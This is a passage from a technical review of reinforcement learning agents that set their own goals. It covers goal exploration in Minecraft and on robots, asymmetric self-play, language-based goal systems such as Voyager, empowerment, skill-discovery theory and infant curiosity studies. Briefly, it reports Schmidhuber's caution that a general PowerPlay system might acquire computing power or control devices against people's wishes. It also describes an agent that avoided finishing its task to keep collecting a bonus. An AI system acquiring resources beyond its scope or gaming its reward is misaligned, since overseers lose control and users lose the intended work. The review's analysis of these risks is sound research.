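In one attempt out of five, the agent left out the alteration and used the result to measure its progress. It compared how close it came to the goal with how close it had come to the most similar earlier goal. This applies the learning-progress idea to success at goals instead of accuracy of prediction.

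Practising with one object helped the agent discover the next. In Minecraft, an agent acting at random found the pickaxe in 0.04% of episodes and never moved the cart in 800,000 episodes. When the goal-setting agent practised moving to different places in the arena, it came across the pickaxe about 10% of the time. When it practised with the pickaxe, it broke blocks in about 1% of episodes, and practising on the blocks led it to the cart in about 8%. Forestier and colleagues call these intermediate skills stepping stones. On the real robot, the left joystick was a stepping stone to the right one even though it controlled nothing, because an arm waving near one joystick sometimes hits the other.

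The table shows how much of each object's range the agents covered in the middle run of each group, except for the cart, where it shows the number of different results. Agents in the "final object only" column set goals for a single advanced object, such as the cart or the ball. Agents in the "all objects at once" column chose a combined target for everything in the scene.

| Object | Random movements | Final object only | All objects at once | Random choice of object | Choice by learning progress | Engineer's order |
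|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick (2D arm) | 0% | 0% | 11% | 36% | 61% | 67% |
| Blocks (Minecraft) | 3% | 3% | 11% | 77% | 84% | 100% |
| Cart (Minecraft) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 162 | 360 | 787 |
| Right joystick (robot) | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 11% | 18% | 17% |
| Lights (robot) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 2.2% |

Even when the only aim is to move the cart, it helps to let the agent practise other things. Agents that set goals only for the cart did no better than agents that moved at random, because they never got near it. In Minecraft, the best results came from a practice schedule set by an engineer who knew the route, but this approach depends on that knowledge being right. In an earlier version of the robot experiment, Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) gave each object a fixed share of the time. In some trials, the arm had not yet discovered the next object when it was time to practise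 with it, and the rest of the schedule was wasted.

At least for the 2D arm, learning progress did better than a random choice of object mainly because it identified the 10 objects that the arm could not control. Random choice wasted most of its goals on those objects, and it did about as well as learning progress when the researchers removed them. Identifying such objects is useful in a real room, where a robot can't affect most of what it sees.

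In another comparison, agents with a separate set of goals for each object did far better than agents with one combined target. Forestier and colleagues credit the separation, but the two groups also varied their movements differently, which makes the result harder to interpret. The successful agents kept the part of a movement that reached the object and varied only what came after, so an arm that had learned to grab the stick went on grabbing it. When the researchers stopped agents with separate goals from doing this, their coverage of the stick fell from 62% to 13%, close to the 11% of the agents with a combined target. For the stick, then, most of the benefit seems to come from how the agent varied its movements. But an agent can vary its movements this way only if its goal specifies an object, so the method also depends on the separation.

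Moving the cart to many different positions is also easier than moving it to a chosen one, so an agent that has produced hundreds of different results with a cart can still be poor at producing the one a user asks for. After the agents had trained in Minecraft, the researchers asked them to move the cart to 1,000 different places. The median success rate was 11% for the learning-progress group, 9% for agents that chose objects at random, and 17% for those that followed the engineer's order. The difference between the first two could be due to chance.

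### A challenger who has to go first

Many goals in these experiments were impossible, and the agents had to find that out by trying. Asymmetric self-play avoids the problem by having one agent, Alice, achieve each goal before a second agent, Bob, attempts it. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train a simulated robot arm at a table (*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, 2021). Earlier researchers had used the method to supplement training on particular tasks, but here it was the only source of training goals.

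Alice and Bob control identical robot arms and start with the same objects in the same places. Alice moves the objects around for a fixed time, and the arrangement she leaves becomes the goal. Bob then has to reproduce it from the original starting point. The goal is known to be possible because an arm like his has just achieved it. A round contains up to five goals. If Bob fails one, Alice goes on setting the rest, but they count as failures for him.

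Alice earns 1 point for any valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails to reach it. A goal is valid if she has moved at least one object noticeably and none has fallen off the table. She loses 3 points if she leaves an object outside a permitted area. Bob earns 1 point for each object he puts in place, loses it if he knocks the object away, and gets 5 more when all the objects are in place. Once Bob can push a block across the table, Alice earns only 1 point for setting that goal, so she has a reason to set a harder one.

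Bob also learns by copying. When he fails, the researchers treat Alice's movements as a demonstration of how to reach the goal. They leave out the goals he solved, because Alice may have reached her arrangement by accident and her route may be clumsier than his. Bob's training minimises a combined loss:

L = L_RL + 0.5 · L_copy

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, and L_copy is smaller when Bob is more likely to take Alice's actions. Large adjustments towards her behaviour sometimes made training unstable, so the researchers limited each update. Once Bob's probability of choosing one of Alice's actions has risen by 20%, raising it further in the same update doesn't reduce L_copy.

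Plappert and colleagues then gave Bob hand-designed tasks that they had kept out of his training. He had to push blocks into position, turn them to show particular faces, hold one in the air and stack two in the right order. Tasks with more varied objects included setting a table and solving simple puzzles. A single policy generalised to many of these tasks, including some with unfamiliar objects. On the block tasks, the researchers compared Bob with agents trained directly on a mixture of the test tasks, and some of those agents failed completely. When the researchers removed parts of the method, they found that copying Alice was critical to Bob's progress.

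This is much closer to what a user wants than PowerPlay's window on a photograph. A person can show Bob the arrangement they would like, and he will often produce it. But the result is narrow, because every test goal was an arrangement of objects on a table, the only kind Alice could set, and all the tests were in simulation. Alice's reward also ignores whether an arrangement is useful. She earns 5 points if Bob cannot reproduce it, whether it is a laid table or a heap.

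Agents that set their own goals face a different difficulty when they need to cooperate. Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2023), in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, studied navigation tasks, some of which needed several agents. Agents that pick goals independently rarely choose the same joint goal at the same moment, so they seldom practise it. Groups that chose this way did not master the full range of goals. Ensuring that all agents pursued the same cooperative goal was enough to fix this, and they could learn to agree on one by communicating, without a central controller.

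### Goals in words and in code

A target position describes one outcome, but a sentence can cover many, as Colas and colleagues point out with the example of finding "a red object or a wooden one". An agent can also rearrange the parts of sentences to describe things it has never seen.

IMAGINE, which Colas, Karch and colleagues presented in 2020 in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, sets, practises and checks its own goals in a simulated playground. A simulated partner describes in short sentences what the agent has just done. The agent stores these sentences as goals and trains a classifier to recognise when each one has been achieved. It also looks for sentences that differ by a single word. If it has received "grasp red cat" and "grasp red tree", for example, it treats "cat" and "tree" as interchangeable. If it has also stored "grow red cat",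 it can then set itself the new goal "grow red tree".

Some of these invented goals are impossible or make no sense, but agents that invented goals explored more than agents that used only the partner's sentences, and they did better on descriptions that the researchers had held back. For example, the partner never described a plant growing. Animals in the playground grow if the agent brings them food or water, while plants need water. Agents at first brought plants food as well as water, as they would for animals, but those that practised their invented goals learned to favour water. This worked only because their classifier, trained on animals, also recognised growth in plants, and a classifier that got this wrong would have led them to practise the wrong thing.

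Language can describe so many goals that an agent can't try each one to see whether it is improving. MAGELLAN, by Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), trains a language-model agent to estimate its chance of success from the text of a goal. It measures learning progress as the difference between this estimate and one from an older copy of the estimator. If the agent gets better at growing one vegetable, its estimates for vegetables it hasn't tried change too. In a text-based world with a large set of goals, many of them impossible, MAGELLAN was the only method in the comparison that let the agent master every achievable goal, and it adapted when the researchers replaced the goals with new ones. The designers still wrote the goals, but the agent learned which ones to spend its time on.

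Voyager, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), plays Minecraft using a language model, GPT-4, to choose its tasks, without training any neural network. GPT-4 receives information about the character's surroundings, its possessions and its past successes and failures, and proposes a next task, such as making a stone pickaxe. It then writes a program to carry out the task. Voyager runs the program, and GPT-4 revises it in response to error messages. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task has succeeded. If so, Voyager adds the program to a library, where later programs can call it.

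In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier language-model agents. Replacing its proposals with a random sequence of tasks cut the number of items by 93%, since many tasks are impossible out of order. Removing the judge, which tested whether each task had succeeded, cut it by 73%. It is unclear how much Voyager discovered for itself, because GPT-4 was trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, including the usual order in which players make tools.

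OMNI-EPIC, by Faldor, Zhang and colleagues (2024), generates simulated environments as well as tasks. A language model describes a new challenge for a simulated robot, such as crossing a gap on moving platforms, and then writes the code for the scene, the reward and the test of success. In a separate call, a language model compares the challenge with similar ones in an archive and rejects it if it is not interestingly new. The robot then trains by reinforcement learning. Both its successes and its failures go into the archive and influence what the model proposes next. Because the system generates new scenes, it is not limited to a fixed list of objects, as Forestier's robot and Alice were. It does rely on a language model to estimate what people find interesting, much as SENSEI does when it explores a desk.

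### Typical behaviour, and how it goes wrong

These agents tend to begin with easy tasks, for different reasons. PowerPlay looks for the task that is quickest to verify. Alice can only set tasks she can already do. The robots of Forestier and colleagues first learn to control their own hand, because it moves every time, and then whatever the hand happens to touch. Their interest in an object they cannot move stays at exactly zero if the object is static and close to zero if it moves at random. But one in five of their choices is random, which gives them a chance to discover how to move objects that are merely difficult. Two of the Minecraft agents first moved the cart after about 14,000 and 26,000 of 40,000 episodes, and would never have done so if they had ruled it out after their first thousand failures.

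An easy goal can also hold an agent's attention for too long. On the real robot, goals were whole movements, not just end positions, and a hand can move in a great many ways. The robot could keep learning new hand movements for thousands of attempts, so its interest in its hand stayed high long after it had discovered the joysticks. Learning progress protects against the noisy television, which offers nothing to learn, but it does little to stop an agent from pursuing an endless supply of learnable but pointless goals.

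An agent that chases the newest challenge may also lose older skills, and a pair of agents may settle into beating each other's latest habits. Plappert and colleagues had Alice and Bob face earlier versions of their opponent in 20% of games, to stabilise training and prevent forgetting. PowerPlay's third condition is stricter, but checking it takes more computation as the collection of skills grows, unless most changes affect only a few skills. Schmidhuber also describes a looser version in which the agent may forget a skill if overall performance improves.

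Wang and colleagues found that Voyager's task generator proposed making copper swords, which did not exist in Minecraft at the time. They also found that its judge sometimes failed to accept spider string as evidence that the character had beaten a spider. The judge's error wastes time on a skill the agent already has. A false report of success is worse, because a program that does not work goes into the library and later programs build on it. It is also harder to notice, because the agent's own records will look fine. Alice and Bob avoid this problem because the simulator tracks the position of every block, and Forestier's robot had sensors and a camera for each object that mattered. A household robot has no such guarantee if it must judge from its own camera whether the table is properly laid.

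### Whose goals are they?

In every one of these systems, people supplied a good deal of what the agent needed to set a goal.

| System | What the designers supplied | What the system worked out |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPlay | The form of a task and the three conditions | Each task and the change that solves it |
| Goal exploration | The objects to track and a measure of distance | Target outcomes and how often to practise with each object |
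| Asymmetric self-play | The objects, the scoring rules and the test of success | Arrangements to reproduce |
| IMAGINE | The partner's sentences and the word-swapping rule | New sentences and a classifier for success |
| MAGELLAN | The goals and the tests of success | Where it is likely to improve |
| Voyager and OMNI-EPIC | A language model trained on human text, and its instructions | Tasks, programs and, in OMNI-EPIC, worlds |

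Critics conclude that the goals are not really the agent's own. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) argue this from enactive cognitive science, which holds that perceiving and thinking are things a body does through its dealings with the world. They distinguish an agent's ability to judge how well it is doing, which reinforcement learning agents have, from the source of the standard it judges by, which is usually a reward function that somebody wrote. They accept that learning progress and self-made goals reduce the agent's dependence on a standard written by someone else, but deny that either removes it. Cloos and colleagues raise a similar doubt about language-model agents in *Is this machine playing?*.

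In the enactive view, a living thing has its own standards because it has to keep itself alive. Food and cliff edges matter to it whether or not anyone has assigned them a score. Forestier's arm is no worse off when it misses the joystick, although a number in its memory is lower than it might have been.

An obvious reply is that children do not choose their starting point either, so if inherited equipment disqualified a goal from being one's own, children would have no goals of their own. They inherit drives and a body that can grasp some things and not others, and adults give them toys, words and opinions about what is worth doing. IMAGINE's partner describes what the agent has done, much as a parent does when talking to a toddler.

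I think of the reply as half successful.

The comparison with children answers the simple version of the objection, that an agent's goal is someone else's if the designers supplied anything. Rafiee and Sutton do not hold that version, because they regard a body as what makes autonomy possible and so would count a child's inherited body as part of its autonomy. They object that nothing is at stake for the machine. The comparison does not answer this, because a child's hunger and fear are tied to staying alive. It is hard to say what would answer it, since Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean maintaining its battery, its hardware or its learned competence. Until someone settles that question, no experiment can show that an agent meets their objection.

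The practical side of the objection is easier to test, because researchers can remove something the designers supplied and measure the effect. Without the division of the world into separate objects, and the careful way of varying movements that depends on it, the Minecraft agents covered 11% of the block combinations instead of 84%. An agent in a room where nobody has listed the objects would probably suffer a similar loss, unless it could work out the list for itself. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) addresses that problem with an agent that learns how to represent goals by observing another agent. The learning agent then does some of the designers' work, but someone still has to provide the other agent for it to watch.

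Giving the agent more of this work also makes it harder to control. Schmidhuber advises against running a general version of PowerPlay on a computer network where it could acquire more computing power or operate physical devices. It would keep inventing unpredictable tasks, some of which might conflict with what people want. A fixed list of objects on a table limits what Alice can learn and do.

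## What theory says about skills learned before the task is known

Alice's challenges prepared Bob for the tasks that Plappert and colleagues tested, but no experiment can test every task a user might set. A proof can cover all of them if its assumptions hold. Several proofs in this area concern agents that learn skills an observer could tell apart. These proofs use mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

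### Mutual information and empowerment

Suppose a television remote has four buttons and each brings up its own channel. Someone who sees only the screen can work out which button the viewer pressed. Mutual information measures how far learning one thing, Y, reduces uncertainty about another, X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures the uncertainty about X before Y is known. It is the average of −log p(x) over the possible values of X. H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Entropy is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms.

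If the viewer is equally likely to press any button, H(X) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. When each button has its own channel, seeing the screen removes all uncertainty about which button was pressed, so the mutual information is also 2 bits. When every button brings up a random channel, seeing the screen doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the mutual information is 0. If a worn remote brings up the button's own channel two times in three, and each of the other channels one time in nine, the mutual information is about 0.55 bits.

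Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the next state:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current state, A is the action and S′ is the next state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could assign probabilities to its actions. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as the options that are available and visible to an organism. A robot arm that can move to four different places has an empowerment of 2 bits. If the arm is wedged in a corner and every action leaves it there, its empowerment is 0. An agent that seeks high empowerment therefore has a reason to stay out of the corner, even with no task.

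The same quantity can be written as H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s), which *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) interprets as diversity minus uncertainty. A noisy television does not attract such an agent because random channels add variety but also just as much uncertainty about what each button will do.

The action probabilities that give the maximum serve only to score a state. *Empowerment* (2013) notes that they differ from the ones an empowerment-driven agent follows. The arm scores 2 bits because it could move in any of four directions, and it doesn't have to keep moving at random to get that score.

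Zhou and colleagues see empowerment as a proxy for being prepared for unknown tasks, and cite work that uses it to explain human behaviour. But they object that the score depends on how someone defines the states. If the state includes a television's channel but not its volume, the volume button adds nothing to the score. The calculation is also slow, and *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard algorithm as unsuitable for robots that must act in real time.

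The empowerment score also does not depend on what the options are worth. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) expresses empowerment on the same scale as log₂ N, the uncertainty about which of N equally likely goals a person has. On that scale, four useless channels give 2 bits, the same as four useful doors.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

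An agent can apply the same idea to whole skills instead of single actions. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method that goes by the title's initials, DIAYN. It works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws a label z, such as a number from 1 to 4. Every label is equally likely, and the agent keeps the same one for the whole episode.
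2. The policy receives the label along with the state, so it can behave differently for each label.
3. A second network, the discriminator, observes each state and estimates the probability of each label, q(z | s).
4. The agent earns log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the chance of drawing that label.
5. The discriminator learns to guess better, and the policy learns to visit states that make the label easier to guess.

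With four labels, p(z) is ¼, so −log p(z) is log 4. The table shows the reward in nats.

| Probability the discriminator gives to the correct label | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | log 4, about 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 (pure guesswork) | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.92 |

The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between labels and states, so the agent raises that bound by increasing its reward. Training is more stable because the agent and the discriminator both gain when the discriminator guesses correctly, whereas Alice gained when Bob failed.

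Keeping the labels equally likely also turned out to matter. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learns which skills to draw. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method becomes more likely to choose skills that have proved empowering from a given starting state. When Eysenbach and colleagues ran it on a simulated running robot, it soon drew only a handful of skills, and the others got no practice.

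Simulated robots trained with DIAYN learned to run, hop, flip and fall over. On two classic control problems, some of the skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but none of its skills walked in a straight line, which a user might need it to do to cross a room.

A more basic weakness of the reward is that it doesn't measure how different the states are. An arm could hold its elbow at 10, 11, 12 or 13 degrees, one angle for each label. If its sensors can distinguish these angles, the discriminator can identify the label with certainty, and the arm receives a reward of 1.39. Carrying a ball to four different corners of the room would earn no more.

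Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that a slight difference is enough to make skills distinguishable, so they also rewarded the agent for acting as randomly as possible within each skill. If the elbow wobbles by several degrees, the four angles become hard to tell apart, so the skills have to spread out to stay distinguishable. But the randomness stops pushing them apart once they no longer overlap.

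### Rewarding distance travelled

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) reports that methods based on mutual information often end up with simple, static behaviours. It replaces mutual information with a measure based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one probability distribution into another, counting both how much probability moves and how far. METRA defines the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. This also works for camera images, where the difference in pixels may be a poor measure of how far the robot has moved.

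A network φ places each state at a point in a small space, and consecutive states may be at most 1 apart. Each skill is a direction z in that space. At each step the agent earns

(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

which is how far it has just moved in that direction. Over an episode the intermediate positions cancel, leaving (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀz, where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. An arm that swings its elbow out and back earns nothing overall. If z has length 1, the agent can earn 50 only by ending in a state at least 50 steps from where it began.

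Because the space has few dimensions, the network can't represent everything, and it tends to represent whatever takes longest to change. For a walking robot, this is its location, since the robot can move its legs in a moment. Park and colleagues say METRA was the first method of its kind to discover varied ways of moving for simulated four-legged and humanoid robots that learned from images.

The reason for the improvement is in dispute. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) point out that METRA in practice enforces its distance limit only on average. They show that learning φ this way is close to maximising a lower bound on mutual information, and that the policy's reward amounts to another such bound plus a term that encourages exploration. The simpler method they built on this analysis performed about as well as METRA on six simulated control tasks. This suggests that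 maximising mutual information can still produce wide-ranging skills if the agent is also rewarded for exploring.

Distance is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. Turning a key in a lock may take only a few steps, while walking to the far end of an empty corridor takes hundreds. If METRA can learn only a few kinds of movement, it could learn to walk the corridor but not to turn the key.

### Why a fixed set of skills cannot suit every task

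Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that learns distinguishable skills by maximising mutual information will not, in general, learn enough of them to always include the best one for the user's task.

One can describe a policy by the share of time the agent spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a world of three rooms, the shares might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If one plots every achievable set of shares, the points fill a solid shape with flat sides and corners. A reward function gives each room a value, and a policy's score is the sum of each share multiplied by that value. For any reward, at least one corner achieves the highest score, and every corner is best for some reward. An agent therefore needs a skill at every corner to have the best skill ready for every reward.

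Skills that maximise mutual information lie at corners of the shape, so each one is the best policy for some reward, but there are too few to cover every corner. With S states and A actions, the shape can have up to A^S corners, but the method learns at most S distinct skills unless the corners are arranged in an unusually regular way. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is up to 1,048,576 corners and at most 10 skills. Adding more labels only produces duplicates. The proof relies on all the skills being equally far from their average. Each new skill adds a condition that the average has to meet, and after S skills there is no freedom left to meet another.

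The same paper has better news about using the skills as a starting point. Suppose the agent picks one of its skills at random, with the probabilities that maximise mutual information, and follows it. Its average share of time in each state is ρ. When the user's reward arrives, the agent moves to new shares, ρ*, at a cost of

(best possible score − score of ρ*) + D(ρ* ‖ ρ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new shares differ from the old ones. The agent chooses ρ* to keep the cost low, while an adversary chooses the reward to make it high. By the theorem, no other starting point has a lower worst-case cost.

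In the world of three rooms, suppose the agent can stay in whichever room it likes. It learns one skill for each room, so its starting shares are ⅓ each. If the adversary puts an enormous reward in one room, the agent has to move there completely, which is a change of log 3, or about 1.10 nats, whichever room it is. For an agent that started with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the change would be 0.22 nats for the first room and 2.30 for either of the others. The even start is therefore best against an adversary, though the uneven one would be better for a user who nearly always wants something from the first room.

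The theorem also depends on using D to measure how much learning a task takes. D corresponds to one perfect step of a learning method that directly adjusts the share of time spent in each state. A real agent instead adjusts a network's weights and has to explore to find out which states it now visits. Eysenbach and colleagues describe their model of adaptation as idealised, and their result gives little indication of how many hours of training a user would save.

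### Exploring once for any later reward

An agent can also record what its actions do and use the record to work out a new policy when a task arrives, rather than rely on a fixed set of skills. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) calculated how much exploration this takes. Their agent first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function and has to find a good policy from its records alone.

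Their algorithm resembles an agent that sets its own goals. For each state and each time step, it invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and 0 otherwise. It learns policies that are good at earning each of these rewards, then repeatedly picks one at random, runs it and records the result. It estimates the probability of every next state by counting what followed each action. Given a user's reward, it can then plan with these estimates.

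If even the best policy for reaching a state gets there only once in a million episodes, the agent can't learn much about that state, but the state also can't add much to the average score. Jin and colleagues therefore require good coverage only of states that some policy can reach with a reasonable probability.

With S states, A actions and H steps in an episode, the number of episodes that suffices is of the order of

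H⁵S²A / ε²

where ε is how far the agent's score may fall short of the best possible. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. With high probability, the same records then work for any number of rewards, including rewards that an adversary chooses after seeing how earlier ones turned out.

They also proved that every method with this guarantee needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes. An agent that knows its reward in advance needs only about H²SA/ε². Not knowing the task therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by roughly S, which is a factor of 100 in a world with 100 states. The agent needs the extra episodes because it must learn the chance of reaching each of the S states after every action, in case a later reward depends on small differences in those chances.

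Later work suggests that most of this extra exploration comes from preparing for every conceivable reward. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm for a related problem with N reward functions in the planning phase. The exploration it needs grows with SA log N, without the second factor of S. Preparing for 1,000 tasks instead of 10 only triples log N. This is encouraging for a user whose requests are varied but limited.

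### When an internal reward misleads

Jin and colleagues designed their agent to cover the whole world, so it explores well. An agent that follows surprise or another internal reward is not guaranteed to. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) analyses when these rewards help and when they mislead agents that also have an external reward.

They treat everything the agent has experienced as part of its state. This is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, of the title. The value of being in state s with history h then has two parts:

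V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

V is the external reward an ideal learner could expect from a given place, and h₀ is the learner's history before it has learned anything. The bracketed term is the value of information, the amount by which experience has raised that expected reward. The other term is the value of opportunity, the reward a learner with no experience could expect from the same place.

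An agent that explores an empty part of a maze gains useful information, because it then knows to search elsewhere. A reward for surprise can mislead the agent into watching a television that shows random noise, even though nothing it sees there will increase its later score. The opposite reward, for predicting what comes next, can keep an agent safe near a cliff, but in a harmless building it may lead the agent to just stare at a blank wall.

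To prevent this, Lidayan and colleagues recommend bonuses of the form

γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

where φ is a score for everything experienced so far, such as the number of different levers the agent has tried. They proved that bonuses of this form, and only these, always leave the best way of learning unchanged. An ordinary agent, which is trying to find a single good policy, needs a further condition: φ must have an upper limit and never fall. The bonus then fades, and the policy that is best with the bonus eventually becomes almost as good as the one that is best without it.

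Like Hou and colleagues, they used a car that has to climb out of a valley. When the agent received a bonus for being far from the bottom, it avoided the finish to keep collecting the bonus. When φ was instead the greatest distance it had reached so far, smoothed over time, the agent learned to finish sooner than it did without a bonus. It could not collect this bonus forever because the valley has a limited width.

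This guarantee is about protecting an external reward, so it offers little guidance when there isn't one. If γ is below 1 and φ is bounded, the bonuses over an endless run add up to −φ(h₀) whatever the agent does. With no other reward, an ideal agent would have no reason to prefer one behavior to another. The value of information also depends on what the agent will have to do later. Knowing which channels the television shows won't help it get through a maze, but will help if the next user asks for the news.

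### Subtasks that respect the main reward

By contrast, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent should take the reward of its main task into account even while it practises a subtask. Their agent sets itself a subtask, learns a skill that solves it, learns to predict where the skill leads and what reward it collects on the way, and uses these predictions to plan.

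Their subtasks aim at a feature of the world, such as being in a doorway. While the agent practises, it continues to receive the main reward. When it stops, it also receives its estimate of how much the final state is worth, with a bonus if the feature is present:

stopping value = v(s) + (w̄ − w) · x(s)

Here v(s) is the estimated value of the state for the main task, and x(s) is the strength of the feature. The weight w is what the feature currently contributes to that value, and w̄ is one of the highest values that w takes over time. The agent learns to reach the doorway as if doorways were at their most valuable, but it still accounts for any reward it loses on the way.

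One example uses two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the far room and a reward of -1 for every step in a patch of ground between its starting point and the door. A skill that ignores the main reward takes the shortest path, straight across the patch, while a reward-respecting skill goes around it. Planning with the reward-respecting skill was much faster than planning with single actions alone, but adding the shortest-path skill instead made planning slower. Each extra skill gives the planner another possibility to consider, and the shortest-path skill was seldom worth choosing.

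In a larger world of four rooms, where moves sometimes went in the wrong direction, reward-respecting skills again gave the fastest planning among the four kinds of skill tested. Planning with single actions started slowly but ended with a slightly higher estimated value, possibly because of errors in the estimates. When Sutton and colleagues made the bonus very large, the agent went back to taking the shortest path.

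These small worlds show that learning a skill without regard to reward can be worse than having no skill, but the agent had access to the main reward while it practised, unlike an agent in a free-play phase. Sutton and colleagues assume that the world keeps behaving in much the same way while the agent's estimates of what is valuable change, as in chess, where the rules are fixed but a player can only estimate the value of most positions. The theorems about skills and exploration instead allow for a user who might want anything.

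| Work | Assumption about later tasks | What the agent prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021 theorem | An adversary may choose any reward | A starting point for further learning |
| Jin and colleagues | An adversary may choose any number of rewards | Records that it can plan with |
| Lidayan and colleagues | External rewards come from a known range of possible worlds | Knowledge that increases the external reward |
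| Sutton and colleagues | One main reward applies throughout, while estimates of value change | Skills and predictions for planning |

Many real users fall between these assumptions. Someone with a household robot may not know what they will ask for next month, but they know they don't want it to break glasses or run down its battery. A designer could penalize both during free play and leave the rest of the reward unspecified. Skills learned this way would account for the part of the reward that all the user's tasks share. Alice's penalty for leaving objects out of bounds worked similarly.

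### What the proofs leave out

Jin and colleagues count states one by one, which is possible in a small grid. But a room with 20 objects, each in one of 10 places, has 10²⁰ arrangements, and a bound that grows with the square of that number is too large to be useful. The limit of S skills in the 2021 theorem also has no practical effect there, because no robot will practise 10²⁰ skills.

One way around this is to describe states by a shorter list of features. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the two-phase problem to worlds whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) quotes a bound for this approach of the order of d³H⁶ log(1/δ)/ε², where d is the number of features and δ is the allowed probability of failure. This bound does not depend on the number of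 states. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) finds that, in linear worlds, not knowing the reward makes the problem no harder. However, the approach requires someone to supply features that make the world linear, and a robot with a camera usually has to learn its own features.

The 2021 theorem allows each skill a separate policy, but in practice the skills share one neural network, which may be unable to represent some of the corners. In a simple grid, DIAYN's best solution is known to divide the states evenly among the skills, but nobody has proved that training a neural network will reach it.

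The worst-case assumption also describes most users poorly, because they don't choose tasks to make their agent fail. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) instead studies average performance over rewards drawn at random. The agent condenses each reward into a short description and immediately uses the policy it has prepared for that description. Many rewards share a description, so the best policy for a description is the one that is optimal for the average of those rewards. For example, if the description doesn't distinguish "ball in the box" from "ball beside the box", the agent has to use the same policy for both.

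Ollivier shows how to optimise the descriptions for several kinds of random reward. One kind is white noise, where the reward in each state is independent of the reward in every other. Optimising for white noise gives almost the same objective as VISR, an existing method that combines distinguishable skills with fast adaptation to new rewards. There is therefore some justification for learning distinguishable skills when the aim is good average performance across rewards, as well as when the aim is good worst-case performance.

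White noise is an odd model of what people want because it gives unrelated values to nearly identical states. Someone who asks for a fork beside a plate will usually be just as happy if it lands a centimetre to the left. Ollivier also considers smoother rewards, which give similar values to states that tend to follow one another, and rewards for reaching one or more randomly chosen states. None of these reflects the fact that people often want tables laid and seldom want forks on the floor. A designer could add that information by collecting examples of what users ask for, but the agent would then be preparing for tasks that people had already described.

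## Studies of infants and children at play

Researchers often cite infants, who practise for years before anyone can say which skills they will need, as evidence that an agent can learn a great deal without a set task. The comparison depends on the claims that children choose what to explore in much the way curious agents do and that playing makes them better at later tasks. Psychologists have done many experiments on how children explore, but they have much less evidence about the long-term effects of play.

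### What holds an infant's attention

Eight-month-olds can't say what interests them, so researchers measure how long they look. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants of about that age a series of cartoon boxes that opened and closed every two seconds. Some boxes nearly always contained a toy when they opened, some almost never did, and in others the toy appeared at random. The animation stopped when the infant looked away for more than a second.

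The researchers scored each event with a model of an ideal learner that counts how often each outcome has occurred, starting from a count of one for each. If the toy has appeared four times out of four, the model gives it a 5 in 6 chance of appearing next time. Surprise is again −log₂ of an event's probability, so another appearance scores 0.26 bits and an empty box scores 2.58.

Infants were most likely to look away at very predictable or very surprising events, and least likely at events with about 1.25 bits of surprise, or a 42% chance of happening. A second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes on the screen, found the same U-shaped pattern. In the first experiment, the effect was small and only just statistically significant. It raised the rate of looking away by about 5% for an event one standard deviation from average surprise. In the second experiment, the increase was 31%,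 although those infants looked away more readily at predictable events than at surprising ones.

The result supports Berlyne's idea about intermediate novelty, but it doesn't show that infants avoid the noisy-TV problem. If a toy appears at random half the time, every opening of the box has a surprisal of about 1 bit, however long the infant has watched. That is close to the level that held infants' attention best, so an infant who followed this preference alone might never stop watching.

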